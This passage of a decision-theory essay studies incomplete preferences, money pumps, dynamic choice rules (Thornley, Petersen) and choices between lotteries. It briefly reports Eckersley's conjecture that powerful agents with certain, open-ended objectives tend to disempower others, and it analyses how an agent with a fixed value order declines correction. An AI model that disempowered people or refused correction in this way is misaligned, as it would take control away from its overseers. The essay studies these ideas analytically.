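Finding some completion is easy if an order has gaps but no cycles. The agent can rank first any option that has nothing above it, then repeat with the remaining options. Cycles make the task hard because the agent has to give up at least one preference in each cycle and presumably wants to give up as few as possible.

Computer scientists call this the minimum feedback arc set problem. It is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the number of options, and most experts believe none exists. Charbit, Thomassé and Yeo, in *The minimum feedback arc set problem is NP-hard for tournaments*, credit this general result to Lawler and Karp. They and Alon, in *Ranking tournaments*, prove that the problem remains NP-hard even when the agent has ranked every pair. Checking every order is impractical for more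 than a small number of options, because twenty options have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders.

Gaps make the repair harder still. If the agent has ranked every pair, polynomial-time methods can come as close as one likes to the smallest number of reversals, according to *Minimizing Time-to-Rank* (2019). Even ranking the options by how many comparisons they win never needs more than five times the minimum. But if some comparisons are missing, *The Strong Maximum Circulation Algorithm* (2023) reports that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a result within any constant factor of the minimum, provided a well-known conjecture in complexity theory is true.

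An agent could instead draw up several complete orders and look for a single order that differs least from them overall. *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (2026) shows that finding it is NP-hard even with three orders. The difficulty comes from having only rankings, since an agent with three utility functions on a common scale could average them.

This matters little when there are only a few options, since anyone can check all six rankings of San Francisco, Berkeley and San Jose. It matters more for the claim that an agent should have sorted out its whole ranking in advance.

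In *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, the pseudonymous writer niplav compares two methods for turning inconsistent preferences into consistent ones, having looked for academic work on how to do this and found none. In a shorter summary, niplav (2023) explains that the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms are a convenient standard of consistency and that using them isn't an endorsement. The first method represents each preference as an arrow between two options and finds the total orders that require adding and removing the fewest arrows. If there are no arrows to begin with, all n! orders of n options require the same number of changes.

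Even with some arrows, there is seldom a single nearest order. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* gives results for all 33,554,432 possible patterns of arrows among five options. A pattern had 9.43 nearest orders on average, and fewer than one in ten had only one. The average was 4.91 for four options and about 18 in a sample of six-option patterns. The patterns include absurd ones, such as those where an option is preferred to itself, so the averages don't describe anyone's actual preferences, but they do suggest that the number of equally good repairs grows quickly with the number of options. niplav proposes choosing among the repairs with voting rules, or with the methods philosophers have devised for people who are unsure which moral theory is true.

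The second method, HodgeRank, assigns each option a number so that the differences between the numbers fit the preferences as closely as possible, much as Armstrong's later version does. Its running time is proportional to the cube of the number of options, and it gives a single answer if ties are allowed. For the cycle of three cities, that answer is a three-way tie, so the traveller loses all her preferences. The first method keeps two of them and reverses the third, but doesn't determine which one.

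Counting arrows can also reverse the wrong preference. Suppose someone prefers D to C, prefers C to both E and F, and prefers both E and F to D. The preference for D over C belongs to two cycles. Reversing it removes both, so every nearest order reverses it. Yet she may be surer of that preference than of the other four. A commenter on niplav's earlier draft, *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, objected that repairs to human preferences should take account of what people want their preferences to be, and suggested penalties for particular edits. That seems right, but someone then has to set the penalties.

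niplav found no satisfactory method for lotteries. Arrows with strengths attached can't represent the Allais preferences. Arbitrary relations over lotteries can represent them, but these may have no compact description, and niplav couldn't find a way to repair them. Since a totalizing utility function has to rank lotteries, this is a serious problem for any plan to complete an inconsistent order by formula.

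Small repairs are not always safe either. The same essay quotes an example from Katja Grace, who writes about risks from AI. An agent prefers apples to bananas, regards bananas and oranges as equal, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it makes them equal. It still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so the new order is as incoherent as the old one. The middle view therefore works better for gaps than for errors, because filling gaps one at a time is safe if the order has no cycles and the agent tracks what each addition implies, while correcting errors one at a time has no such guarantee.

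### A complete order that declines correction

Suppose the job seeker completes her preference order by setting her weight on career at 0.9. She then values A at 5.7 and B at 3.3, so she takes A. If careful reflection would have led her to a weight of 0.2 instead, A is worth 3.6 and B is worth 5.4, and she loses 1.8 by taking A.

Before she accepts A, a friend offers to help her think it over and correctly predicts that she will end up with a weight of 0.2. By her present weight of 0.9, this is a bad offer, because it would lead her to take B, which is worth 2.4 less to her than A. So she declines, keeps her present weight, and makes the mistake.

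Her order is self-recommending, but so is the order given by any other weight. If she had started at 0.2, she would have refused to move to 0.9, because taking A would then have left her 1.8 worse off. At 0.9, she would accept only a correction that leaves this choice unchanged, such as a move to 0.6, after which she would still take A.

A defender of the fixed weight can ask why 0.2 should count as the correct answer. Perhaps reflection would turn her into someone with different values, and she has no more reason to welcome that than a blow to the head. The question is fair, because the calculation simply assumes that reflection has some authority over what she wants now. If she agrees that it does, then 0.9 was only her estimate, and she was wrong to treat it as final.

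Her original, incomplete order gives her no reason to refuse her friend's help. She doesn't rank A against B, so she doesn't mind if thinking it over leads her to B. But she also has no reason to mind if a recruiter talks her into a weight of 0.9. Leaving the gap open makes her easier to correct and to manipulate, and it helps her only if she can tell correction from manipulation.

### The value of waiting

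Suppose the job seeker thinks there is a right weight and that it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If she must choose now, A and B are each worth 3 or 6 with equal probability, an average of 4.5. If she can learn the weight first, she will take A when it is 1 and B when it is 0, and get 6 either way, so learning the weight is worth 1.5 to her. Reflection that gives the right answer with probability 0.8 would still raise her expected value to 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.4.

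These sums assume that u1 and u2 share a unit, so that six points for career are worth the same as six points for home. Her preferences don't establish this, because she could multiply all her home scores by ten without changing how she ranks anything. A would then be worth 18 on average, B 31.5, and waiting 33. She would no longer be torn between the jobs, and waiting would still gain her 1.5, but that would be less than five per cent of B's value. If she divided her home scores by ten instead, waiting would gain her only 0.15.

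So the size of the gain depends on a comparison she hasn't made. But if learning the right weight is free, she can't end up worse off, because whichever weight is right, an agent that learns it first gets a job at least as good as the one it would have taken now.

There also has to be something for her to learn by waiting. If nothing in her values determines a weight, waiting for one to occur to her amounts to tossing a coin between A and B. The coin toss scores 4.5 on both career and home, and she doesn't rank it above either job.

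Waiting usually has a downside. Suppose there is a 1/4 chance that both offers will lapse while she thinks, leaving her with the awful job that scores 0 on everything. Waiting is then worth 3/4 × 6 = 4.5, no more than choosing at once, and any greater risk makes it worse. Smaller choices may not justify even an hour's thought. On a sensible version of the middle view, she would settle those with a rough weight and reflect only on choices that are large, hard to reverse and can be postponed.

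In 1979 the economist David Kreps gave a general account of the wish to keep options open. In his model, an agent ranks menus, which are sets of options it will choose from later. Someone who doesn't know whether she will want fish or steak tomorrow may prefer a restaurant that serves both to one that serves only fish or only steak. If she knew what she would want, a menu would be exactly as good as the best dish on it.

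Kreps assumed that a larger menu is never worse than a smaller one it contains. He also assumed that if adding some options to a menu doesn't improve it, adding them to a larger menu that contains the first doesn't improve that one either. Under these conditions the agent behaves as if it had a list of possible future tastes, found the best option on the menu for each taste, and added up their values. The job seeker's calculation has this form. A menu containing only A or only B is worth 4.5, and a menu containing both is worth 6.

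The agent in Kreps's model prefers flexibility because it is uncertain about its own tastes, yet it ranks every pair of menus. Someone who wants to keep her options open may therefore already have complete preferences.

### Uncertainty about the order itself

This suggests a problem for the middle view. If the job seeker can assign probabilities to the possible weights, she has already filled her gaps. The value of every job is linear in the weight, so her ranking of jobs depends only on the average weight under those probabilities. Someone who thinks 0 and 1 equally likely ranks all jobs, and all lotteries over jobs, exactly as someone sure the weight is 1/2 does.

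The reply is correct, but these two people still differ. The one who is sure of 1/2 would give up nothing to learn more, while the other would give up as much as 1.5. An agent that thinks 0.9 and 0.2 are equally likely to be the right weight values A at 4.65 and B at 4.35, so it takes A if it has to choose at once. If the friend offers to help it find out the weight first, it expects 5.55, so it accepts. Treating the weight as an estimate protects this agent from its own mistake, and it can do that with a complete order. The objection to completing early therefore applies to completing with false certainty.

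The reply requires her to have both probabilities for the weights and a shared unit, and some agents have less than that. Peter Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, considers agents that are uncertain only about which of two outcomes is better. He starts from population ethics, the study of how to compare populations that differ in size and welfare. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that several attractive principles in this field can't all hold, because together they rank some populations in a cycle. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible at present to discard one of the principles and build the rest into an automated system that makes high-stakes decisions about people's lives. He proposes to build in the uncertainty instead.

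One of his proposals is an order with gaps. He proves that turning a single link of a cycle into a gap is never enough. In the example of the three cities, if the traveller still prefers Berkeley to San Francisco and San Jose to Berkeley, transitivity makes her prefer San Jose to San Francisco, so there can't be a gap between those two. At least two of her three preferences have to become gaps.

His other proposal is an uncertain ordering, which gives the probability that one outcome is better than another, as if some total order were correct but nobody knew which. Every total order violates at least one preference in a cycle, so the probabilities that each preference is violated add up to at least 1. In a cycle of n + 1 preferences, at least one is therefore violated with probability 1/(n + 1) or more, which is 1/3 for the three cities.

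Eckersley considers uncertain orderings a more flexible basis for action than orders with gaps. A system could choose at random among the options that are sufficiently likely to be best. Or it could take the option most likely to be best when that option leads the next by a set margin, and otherwise ask a human for supervision. The second rule turns the middle view into a procedure, though someone still has to set the margin, and a human may not be available.

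An uncertain ordering does not always produce a complete order. Suppose the traveller thinks three orders are equally likely, and each keeps two of her preferences and reverses the third. Each preference then holds in two of the three orders, so Berkeley is probably better than San Francisco, San Jose is probably better than Berkeley, and San Francisco is probably better than San Jose. If she always goes to the city that is probably better than the one she is in, she will still take taxis in a circle. To break the cycle, she would need to know how much better each city might be, which again requires a shared unit. Under Eckersley's second rule, she would stop and ask for help, because each city has a 1/3 chance of being the best.

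Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain objectives will try to disempower only those who probably threaten a wide range of objectives. The job seeker whose weight is fixed at 0.9 illustrates a much milder form of this worry, since she has something to lose from anyone who might change her mind.

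He comes closest to the middle view in a suggestion for further work. A system that learns from human feedback might treat what it has learned as comparisons that are too few and too unstable to commit it to any total order. Avoiding cycles would then be an aspiration, and the system might have to keep records and regret past actions in light of what it learned later. The job seeker would need such records too. If she takes A over B in the spring and has to choose between A+ and B in the autumn, she can take A+, or take B and accept that her spring choice was probably a mistake.

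## Whether an agent with gaps can avoid losses over a series of choices

If the job seeker keeps a record of the jobs she has turned down, she can refuse any job that is worse than one of them. Gustafsson's argument rules this out, because under his principle of Separability, lost options are irrelevant to her next choice. If she is allowed to use the record, her gaps might not lead to any losses, and avoiding losses would then give her no reason to fill them.

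Her situation is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) calls a dynamic choice problem, in which each choice seems to serve someone well but the series serves her badly. Whether she can solve it depends on the rule she uses when her preferences don't settle a choice.

### Four rules for the same offers

In the recruiter's basic pump, the job seeker starts with A+ (7, 4) and can swap it for B (3, 6), then B for A (6, 3). She knows about both offers from the start and loses only if she ends up with A.

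The most permissive rule lets her take any option that she doesn't rank below another one on offer. It allows both swaps, and if she tosses a coin each time, she will end up with A a quarter of the time. Planning ahead doesn't prevent this if she applies the rule afresh at the second offer. At the start she can see that she prefers A+ to A, so she may plan to swap once and keep B. But at the second offer A+ is no longer available, so the rule lets her take A.

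Under a stricter rule, which the committee in *Why Subagents?* follows, she swaps only for something she strictly prefers, so she keeps A+. The rule fails when she starts with A and can swap it for B, then B for A+. She refuses the first swap and keeps A when she could have had A+. She would refuse even if she looked ahead, because she would foresee that the rule would stop her from later exchanging B for A+.

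In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen attributes the losses in *Why Not Subagents?* to the agent looking only one step ahead and keeping what it has unless the next option is better. An agent that chooses differently need not lose anything.

Thornley proposes a different rule in *There are no coherence theorems*, which is that an agent should never choose an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. The job seeker may swap A+ for B, but she must then refuse A, so she ends with A+ or B.

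He also shows that the rule never makes her act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows the offers in advance, and she can work out what she would choose later. Suppose she turns down X to reach a choice between Y and Z. The rule could conflict with her preferences only if it excluded Y, because she prefers X to Y, and left her with Z, which she likes less than Y. But then, by transitivity, she would also prefer X to Z, and since she looked ahead, she wouldn't have turned X down.

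The proof assumes that the agent can foresee which options she will have. If she gives up A+ for B, and B then unexpectedly becomes unavailable, leaving her with a choice between A and the slightly worse A−, the rule forbids both. Thornley would blame that loss on her ignorance, which seems right. A more serious limitation is that the rule, as he words it, depends only on the options she has already turned down. If she starts with A and could reach A+ by way of B, the rule still allows her to keep A, because she hasn't yet turned down A+.

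Petersen's rule, dynamic strong maximality, compares whole plans. At each point the agent rules out any plan that is worse than another plan still open to it. If several remain, it also rules out those that were worse than a plan available earlier. It may follow any of the rest and switch between them later if they still pass the test.

| Rule | Possible results when she can swap A+ for B, then B for A | Possible results when she can swap A for B, then B for A+ |
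|---|---|---|
| Take anything not ranked below an alternative, one offer at a time | A+, B or A | A, B or A+ |
| Swap only for something strictly preferred | A+ | A |
| Never take anything ranked below an option already turned down | A+ or B | A, B or A+ |
| Follow a plan that no plan beats | A+ or B | A+ or B |

Ending with A is a loss in both columns, and only Petersen's rule excludes it in both. The rule also works against Gustafsson's scheme of four offers, which forced a cautious job seeker to accept A. Among the jobs she could end up with, A+ is better than A and A−, and B+ is better than B. So she may decline every offer or accept B+ when it is offered, and she has no reason to accept A at the start.

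### Harmless intransitivity

Petersen borrows part of his rule from Richard Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Bradley argues that an agent whose preferences may have gaps shouldn't have to satisfy transitivity either. He imagines a teacher who knows her students' marks only as ranges.

| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
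| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher treats two students as level in a subject if their ranges overlap. She ranks Ann above Bob, since Ann is better at maths and they are level in English. Bob and Carol are each better at one subject, so the teacher ranks them equally. Ann's and Carol's ranges overlap in both subjects, and the teacher leaves them unranked. Transitivity would require her to rank Ann above Carol. Bradley thinks she may do so but doesn't have to.

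Bradley requires only Suzumura consistency, a weaker condition that rules out cycles containing a strict preference, and combines it with a choice rule called strong maximality. The teacher first eliminates any student she ranks below another, then any student she ranks equally with someone she has eliminated, and repeats this until nobody else drops out. If all three compete for a prize, Bob is eliminated because he ranks below Ann, and then Carol is eliminated because she ranks equally with Bob. Bradley proves that, for finite sets of options, this procedure always leaves at least one option if and only if the preferences are Suzumura consistent.

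Under this procedure, Carol could win if Ann were her only rival, but not if Bob enters too, even though Bob can't win himself. Bradley accepts this odd result because he thinks that if someone is indifferent between two options, either both or neither should be open to her. But the teacher may not be indifferent between Bob and Carol. If Carol's maths range rose by a point, the teacher would still prefer neither, and this insensitivity to a small improvement is the usual sign of a gap. If we call it a gap, the teacher's preferences are transitive after all.

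When preferences are transitive, as the job seeker's are, strong maximality is the same as choosing any option that is not ranked below another.

Her choices can still be intransitive. She might be disposed to take B over A+, A over B, and A+ over A. If only one of these choices will ever come up, she loses nothing by having these dispositions. Michael Mandler (2005) calls this "rational intransitivity" in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*. If she faces the choices in a linked series, she breaks the cycle by taking her earlier choices into account and refusing A after she has given up A+ for B.

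The cycle can leave her worse off if the results add up. Suppose she will hold one job this year and another next year, choosing first between A+ and B and then between B and A. If she takes B and then A, her two years total (9, 9), whereas A+ and then B would have totaled (10, 10). She can avoid this by planning both years together, which Petersen's rule requires if she knows about both choices.

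### Petersen's theorems

Petersen proves that his rule works for any finite series of choices. He calls an agent unexploitable if no series of offers can force it into a sure loss. He calls it opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would allow it to. An opportunistic agent is therefore also unexploitable. All his results assume that the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent.

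| How the agent chooses | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time, by strong maximality | No chance events | No offers can force it into a loss |
| Looks ahead and reconsiders at each step, by Petersen's rule | No chance events | It can reach every ending that passes strong maximality at the start, and no others |
| Looks ahead and reconsiders at each step, by Petersen's rule | Chance events whose probabilities don't depend on the agent's later plans | A plan it accepts now stays acceptable, and it would have accepted any later plan from the start |
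| Works backwards from the last choice, by strong maximality | No general guarantee | It may miss a sure gain or accept a loss |
| Works backwards from the last choice, by Petersen's rule | Chance events of any kind | It follows only plans that pass strong maximality among those it can carry out |

An agent can also choose a plan at the start and keep to it whatever happens. Petersen gives no proof for that case, which needs none, since the agent never follows a plan that looked worse than another when it began.

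The condition on chance events excludes some unusual cases. Suppose an employer can predict whether the job seeker would stay for ten years and makes offers only to people who would. The probability of an offer then depends on what she plans to do after receiving it. An agent that simply looks ahead is not guaranteed to avoid losses here, but one that works backwards by Petersen's rule is. Petersen's own example is a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about an agent whose choices someone has predicted.

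An agent that works backwards from its last choice can't predict what it will choose there if it has a gap between the options. Following a method from Rabinowicz, Petersen treats each option the agent might take there as a separate case and compares the results. Strong maximality alone still isn't enough. A and B are both acceptable when they are the only options, but if we add A+, only B stays acceptable. An option can therefore be acceptable when compared only with the others at the last choice, but unacceptable when compared with those in the whole series. Petersen's rule avoids this by taking into account what the agent could have had earlier.

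The theorems also apply to the case in which her employer might propose either of two changes to her job. Petersen's rule forbids her old policy of refusing both and allows the other three policies.

Petersen's *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, on this subject, is forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*. If the theorems are right, money pumps don't show that an agent with gaps will lose anything, because the agent can follow a rule that prevents the loss without ever acting against a preference. The theorems don't show that every such agent will follow the rule. To follow it, the job seeker has to remember what she has turned down, or at least enough to recognize anything worse. With a fixed weight of 0.6 on career, she would have to remember only the weight. A complete order is therefore convenient for someone with a poor memory, but that is far from showing that rationality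 requires one.

### Letting the past break a tie

A defender of Separability can accept the theorems and still ask why the job seeker should care about a job she can no longer have. In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley approaches this question through a puzzle from the philosopher Brian Hedden. One box holds tickets for a safari and another holds tickets for a scuba holiday. On Monday you can put $50 in either box, and on Tuesday you take one of them. You can't compare the holidays, and adding $50 to either one doesn't make you prefer it. It seems irrational to put the money in one box and take the other, since you could have had the same holiday and the $50.

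Three plausible claims conflict here: preferences can have gaps, any option that nothing beats is permissible, and taking the box without the money is not permissible. Philosophers who insist on complete preferences deny that there can be gaps. Hedden seems to accept that you may take either box. Bradley denies that an option is permissible whenever nothing beats it.

Bradley thinks your preferences forbid an option if you prefer another, and permit it if it is at least as good as every alternative. When neither is true, your preferences don't settle whether you may take it, and you have to pick. People also pick when they are indifferent, such as between identical cans of soup, and then any method will do. But he argues that some ways of picking across a gap are more rational than others. Putting the money in the safari box commits you to picking that box on Tuesday, much as asserting something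 commits you to its logical consequences even if you haven't worked them out.

The commitment doesn't require a plan, so it still applies if you didn't expect Tuesday's choice. It also doesn't conflict with any of your preferences. Bradley compares it to a policy of regular exercise, which is worth having even though there is no strong reason to exercise on a given day. You have to choose one of the boxes somehow, so you may as well do it in a way that keeps the $50.

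This is the limited exception to Separability that the job seeker needed to answer Gustafsson, since it applies only when her preferences don't settle the choice. But Bradley leaves open whether the option she picks this way is obligatory or only recommended. If it is only recommended, she is still permitted to take the loss, and Gustafsson can repeat that a rational agent shouldn't be permitted to. If it is obligatory, Gustafsson has to object to the exception itself.

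Other philosophers think Monday's choice affects Tuesday's by changing what you prefer. On one view, which Bradley finds in Sarah Moss's work, you decide by identifying with one of the complete orders your preferences allow and then choosing by it. Robert Williams has considered a similar view, on which deciding settles what you prefer, so once you put the money with the safari tickets, you prefer that box to the other. Bradley objects that this requires you to change your mind more than the puzzle calls for. It also excludes compromises like the undominated policy worth (4, 4), which no weighted sum ranks highest. But if these philosophers are right, an agent fills some of its gaps by choosing.

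### Whether past choices close the gaps

Petersen worries about a similar result for his own rule. Each choice might limit what the rule permits the agent to do later, until it behaves like an agent with complete preferences. He calls this trammelling, and his answer depends on how much the agent foresees.

He and Eric Chen argue that no trammelling occurs when the choices are foreseen. They rely on Richard Bradley's distinction between what an agent's preferences permit, what they require, and what the agent does. Suppose a mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, and each is five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there. That doesn't show that it prefers hay, or that it wasn't free to go to the water.

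The job seeker is in the same position when she knows about both the recruiter's offers. She may end with A+ or B. If she swaps A+ for B, she will certainly refuse A, but A was never a permissible ending, so her first choice hasn't ruled out any ending that was permissible before. Petersen presents this as a conceptual argument, not a theorem, and it faces a serious objection.

Petersen does have theorems for agents that are unaware of some of their choices. Unlike an uncertain agent, an unaware agent assigns no probability to what is about to happen. It thinks it has reached the end of the series and then finds another choice. Petersen proves that the agent's freedom is unaffected if the new choice involves only options that were already available, at least when there are no chance events.

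An unexpected option can make an agent's choice depend on its past. Suppose the job seeker believes that her choice between A+ and B is final, and she takes B. The recruiter then surprises her with an offer of A. Petersen extends his rule to such cases by forbidding the agent to take anything worse than an option it knew it could have had. A is worse than A+, so she must keep B, although she doesn't rank A against B and could have taken either if she had never been offered A+. When she foresaw the offer of A, she rejected it from the start by comparing it with A+. Here she hadn't considered A when she took B, and she must now reject it because she passed up A+ earlier.

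Petersen grants this and proves limits on how far it can go. If preferences are transitive and there are no chance events, the agent always remains free to choose among options that it can't compare with each other and that no option beats. If comparability is also transitive, the options fall into groups, and the agent can compare two options exactly when they are in the same group. At least as many options then remain open as there are groups.

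For example, someone might compare jobs only within the same city and prefer the better-paid one. She will never have to treat the best job in Rome as better than the best job in Paris, however many surprises she meets. But with fifty jobs in each city and no ties in pay, this guarantee covers only those two jobs out of a hundred.

The job seeker doesn't meet the condition for the count, because she can compare the dream job, which scores (10, 10), with both A+ and B but can't compare A+ with B. The guarantee for options that nothing beats does apply to her, but it protects neither A+ nor B when the dream job is on the list, because the dream job beats both. If she turns down a job that scores (7, 5), she can't later take A+, which is worse than that job, but she can take B. As she turns down more offers, her gaps among ordinary jobs may close, but those among the best jobs won't.

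### Whether the agent has completed its preferences in effect

In a comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objects that the argument about foreseen choices only moves the trammelling to the start. The agent somehow picks one of its permissible plans, and from then on it behaves as though it had complete preferences that agree with the plan. This is so even though nobody knew beforehand which plan it would pick.

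To judge the objection, we need to separate three claims: that a single history of choices fits some utility function, that everything the agent would do in every possible history fits the same function, and that the agent has such a function, meaning that its preferences really are complete.

An example adapted from Petersen's replies shows how they differ. Suppose the job seeker will take two part-time posts whose scores are added together. In spring she chooses between A and B+, and in autumn between A+ and B.

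| Spring | Autumn | Total score | Weights on career for which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A+ | (13, 7) | above 2/3 |
| A | B | (9, 9) | none |
| B+ | A+ | (11, 11) | between 1/3 and 2/3 |
| B+ | B | (7, 13) | below 1/3 |

Taking A and then B is worse on both scores than taking B+ and then A+. Petersen's rule forbids the first plan and allows the other three.

Whichever of these she follows, her history fits some weight. That proves very little, because we can fit a utility function to any history by giving the highest number to whatever she ended up with. A single history can also make a sensible agent look foolish. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025) considers someone who invests and then pulls back, even though never investing seems better. This need not be a mistake, because advice to skip investments you will later abandon is useless if you can't yet know which those are,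 and advice never to invest would harm people who go on investing when conditions turn out to be good. Likewise, the job seeker who swaps A+ for B and then B for A may have learned something between the two swaps.

The claim about every possible history is stronger, and her gaps can make it false. Suppose that if she faced the two choices repeatedly from the beginning, she would sometimes follow each of the three permissible plans. A utility function that adds up the values of the two posts would have to rank these plans equally. B+ with A+ would then have the same total as A with A+, so B+ and A would have the same value. B+ with A+ would also have the same total as B+ with B, so A+ and B would have the same value. But B+ is worth more than B, so A would be worth more than A+, which contradicts her preference for A+ over A.

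Petersen makes a similar point about single choices. If we called the agent indifferent between A+ and B because she may take either, we would wrongly predict that she must take B+ when it is also available.

This answers Wentworth only if we count what the agent would do if she started afresh. He is asking how she behaves after she has picked a plan, and he is often right about that. When an agent foresees a wide enough range of trades, any plan that wastes nothing agrees with a single weight almost everywhere. The plan covers every contingency she expects, so once she has picked it, her behaviour in all the foreseen histories fits one utility function. Petersen's theorems are consistent with this. They guarantee that she could have picked a different plan, but that is little help to someone who has to deal with her afterwards.

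The objection would always succeed if we treated "B after giving up A+" as a different outcome from plain B and gave each its own number. The job seeker's refusal to swap B for A would then be an ordinary preference. But Seamus Bradley points out that the two outcomes differ only in their past, and an agent that accepts Separability has no reason to prefer one to the other. Someone who rejects Separability could allow the distinction, but the function would then record what the job seeker does without measuring how good job B is.

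An agent whose foreseen behaviour fits one utility function need not have that function. Suppose the job seeker takes B+ in spring, intending to take B in autumn, and a friend then asks her to take A+ instead. If she gives career a weight of 0.2, B is worth 5.4 to her and A+ is worth 4.6, so she would want something worth 0.8 in return. If she has no such weight and only planned to take B, she can agree without asking for anything, because taking B+ and then A+ is also permissible. Her spring choice still limits which requests she can agree to. If she had taken A in spring, she would refuse to give up A+ for B in autumn, because she should not end up with (9, 9) when she could have had (11, 11).

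Observers may not be able to tell whether an agent has gaps in its preferences. Richard Bradley shows how to recover the gaps from choices, but his method requires knowing everything the agent might permissibly choose from every list of options. On his definitions, an agent strictly prefers A+ to A if it never permissibly chooses A when A+ is available. It is indifferent between two options if, whenever both are on the list, either both are permissible or neither is. If neither relation holds, there is a gap. Adding A+ to a list of A and B reveals the gap between A and B, because A stops being permissible and B doesn't. Actual choices reveal much less. If someone takes a banana when she could have had an apple, we learn only that her preferences permitted the banana.

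A job seeker who settled every gap by taking the job with the larger total score would therefore always make the same choices as someone with a weight of 1/2, but she would still have no preference in cases where that person has one. If the recruiter asked her to settle her gaps another way, such as with a weight of 0.6, she could agree without giving up anything she preferred, as long as she took account of what she had already turned down. Someone who had a weight of 1/2 would expect to lose by making the same change.

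## What gaps do to choices between lotteries

The job seeker can protect herself over a series of choices by remembering what she has turned down. This doesn't help her with a single choice between two lotteries, where she needs to know how a gap between two jobs affects the value of a chance of getting one of them. Some principles for choosing under risk conflict when preferences have gaps, even though they look equally safe when preferences are complete. Anyone who defends gaps therefore has to reject at least one of these principles.

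### Two boxes and a coin toss

Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, considered people who have no preference between two items and still have none after a small improvement, or "mild sweetening", to either. His puzzle about such people is called opaque sweetening. In a version for the job seeker, a recruiter tosses a fair coin and seals contracts in two boxes according to how it lands. The job seeker doesn't see the coin, and she may take one box.

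| | Heads | Tails | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left box | A+ (7, 4) | B+ (4, 7) | (5.5, 5.5) |
| Right box | B (3, 6) | A (6, 3) | (4.5, 4.5) |

If the coin landed heads, the left box holds A+ and the right box holds B. If it landed tails, the left box holds B+ and the right box holds A. Either way, she has a gap between the two items. But the left box has a higher average on both scores, and it offers an even chance of A+ or B+, while the right box offers an even chance of A or B. She may obviously take the left box, but it is a puzzle whether she must.

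Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision Theory for Agents with Incomplete Preferences* (2013), set out Hare's arguments on each side. One argument for letting her take the right box is that she knows she would have no preference between the boxes if she looked inside both, and it seems permissible to defer to a better-informed version of herself. Another is that she already knows she has no preference between the contents, whatever they are.

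On the other side, the bonus is a reason to take the left box, and she knows of no reason to take the right one. Hare also compared the puzzle with a simpler case. Suppose there is only one box, which holds A or B depending on the coin, and she can take it with or without the bonus. She should obviously take the bonus. Doing so gives her an even chance of A+ or B+ rather than an even chance of A or B, just as taking the left box does in the original puzzle. If only the chances matter, she must take the left box too.

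Hare developed a theory for each side. Prospectism permits an option if and only if some completion of the agent's preferences gives it the highest expected utility. The left box has an expected utility of 5.5 and the right box 4.5 whatever weight she gives to career, so prospectism requires her to take the left one. Deferentialism lets her use a different completion for each state. If she gives career a weight near 0 in the heads state and near 1 in the tails state, the right box's contract is worth about 6 in both states and the left box's about 4, so she may take the right box. Hare leaned towards prospectism.

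Deferentialism is hard to accept even where gaps play no part. *Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman 2023) shows that it permits someone to refuse an excellent bet on a single good. Suppose the job seeker could gain 100 points at home on heads and lose 1 on tails, with no change to her career. If she gives home a weight of 0.001 on heads and 0.999 on tails, the gain is worth only 0.1 and the loss 0.999, so deferentialism permits her to turn the bet down.

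### The case for taking either box

Bales and colleagues also think she may take either box, but they rely on a weaker principle. Their principle, Competitiveness, permits any option whose outcome in every state is no worse than that of any alternative. They apply it only when the agent's choice doesn't affect which state occurs. Otherwise someone who heard an air-raid siren could justify staying out of the shelter by reasoning that she will either die or survive, and that in both cases she would rather not spend the night there.

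Both boxes are competitive, so she may take either. Bales and colleagues answer Hare's argument about the bonus by denying that the bonus gives her the kind of reason he needs. She would rather have it if other things were equal, but they aren't, because it comes with a different job. To show how counting items separately can mislead, they imagine that your house has burnt down and a charity offers you a voucher for either a suit shop or a casual clothes shop. The charity tosses a coin to decide which voucher goes in which of two boxes, and adds a dollar to the right box. If the coin lands heads, it also adds a suit to each box, so the left box holds a suit and the casual voucher, a combination you like far more than anything else on offer. You should take the left box, even though both boxes give you the same chance of each voucher and of a suit, and only the right one has the dollar.

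This objection counts against Hare's argument as a general rule, because items can be worth more together than apart. It is weaker against the job seeker example, because the bonus adds one point to each score whichever job it comes with.

Bales and colleagues also respond to the comparison with a single box. Suppose the recruiter rolls a die, and the left box holds A+ on a six and B+ otherwise, while the right box holds B on a six and A otherwise. The left box averages (4.5, 6.5) and the right box (5.5, 3.5), so prospectism permits either. But with a single box she should take the bonus whatever the odds. They conclude that the single box is an easy case because the bonus improves the outcome in every state, which isn't true of the two boxes.

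But a prospectist can explain the difference. When the odds are uneven, the right box gives her a better chance of the job that suits her career, which is a reason to take it. With these scores, she must take the left box if its chance of holding A+ is between 1/3 and 2/3.

Competitiveness can also conflict with ordinary judgments about risk, as Lederman shows with two bets on the same coin. Suppose the first bet changes the job seeker's career score by −4 on heads and +4 on tails, and the second changes her home score by −2 on heads and +4 on tails. If she values each score linearly and is neutral about risk, the first bet is as good as no change and the second is as good as gaining a point at home. She should therefore prefer the second. But compared with the first bet, the second leaves her 4 points better off on career and 2 worse off at home on heads, and 4 worse off on career and 4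 better off at home on tails. She has a gap in both states, so Competitiveness lets her take the first bet. To keep Competitiveness, she would have to give up the usual way of valuing bets that involve only one score.

### Stochastic dominance

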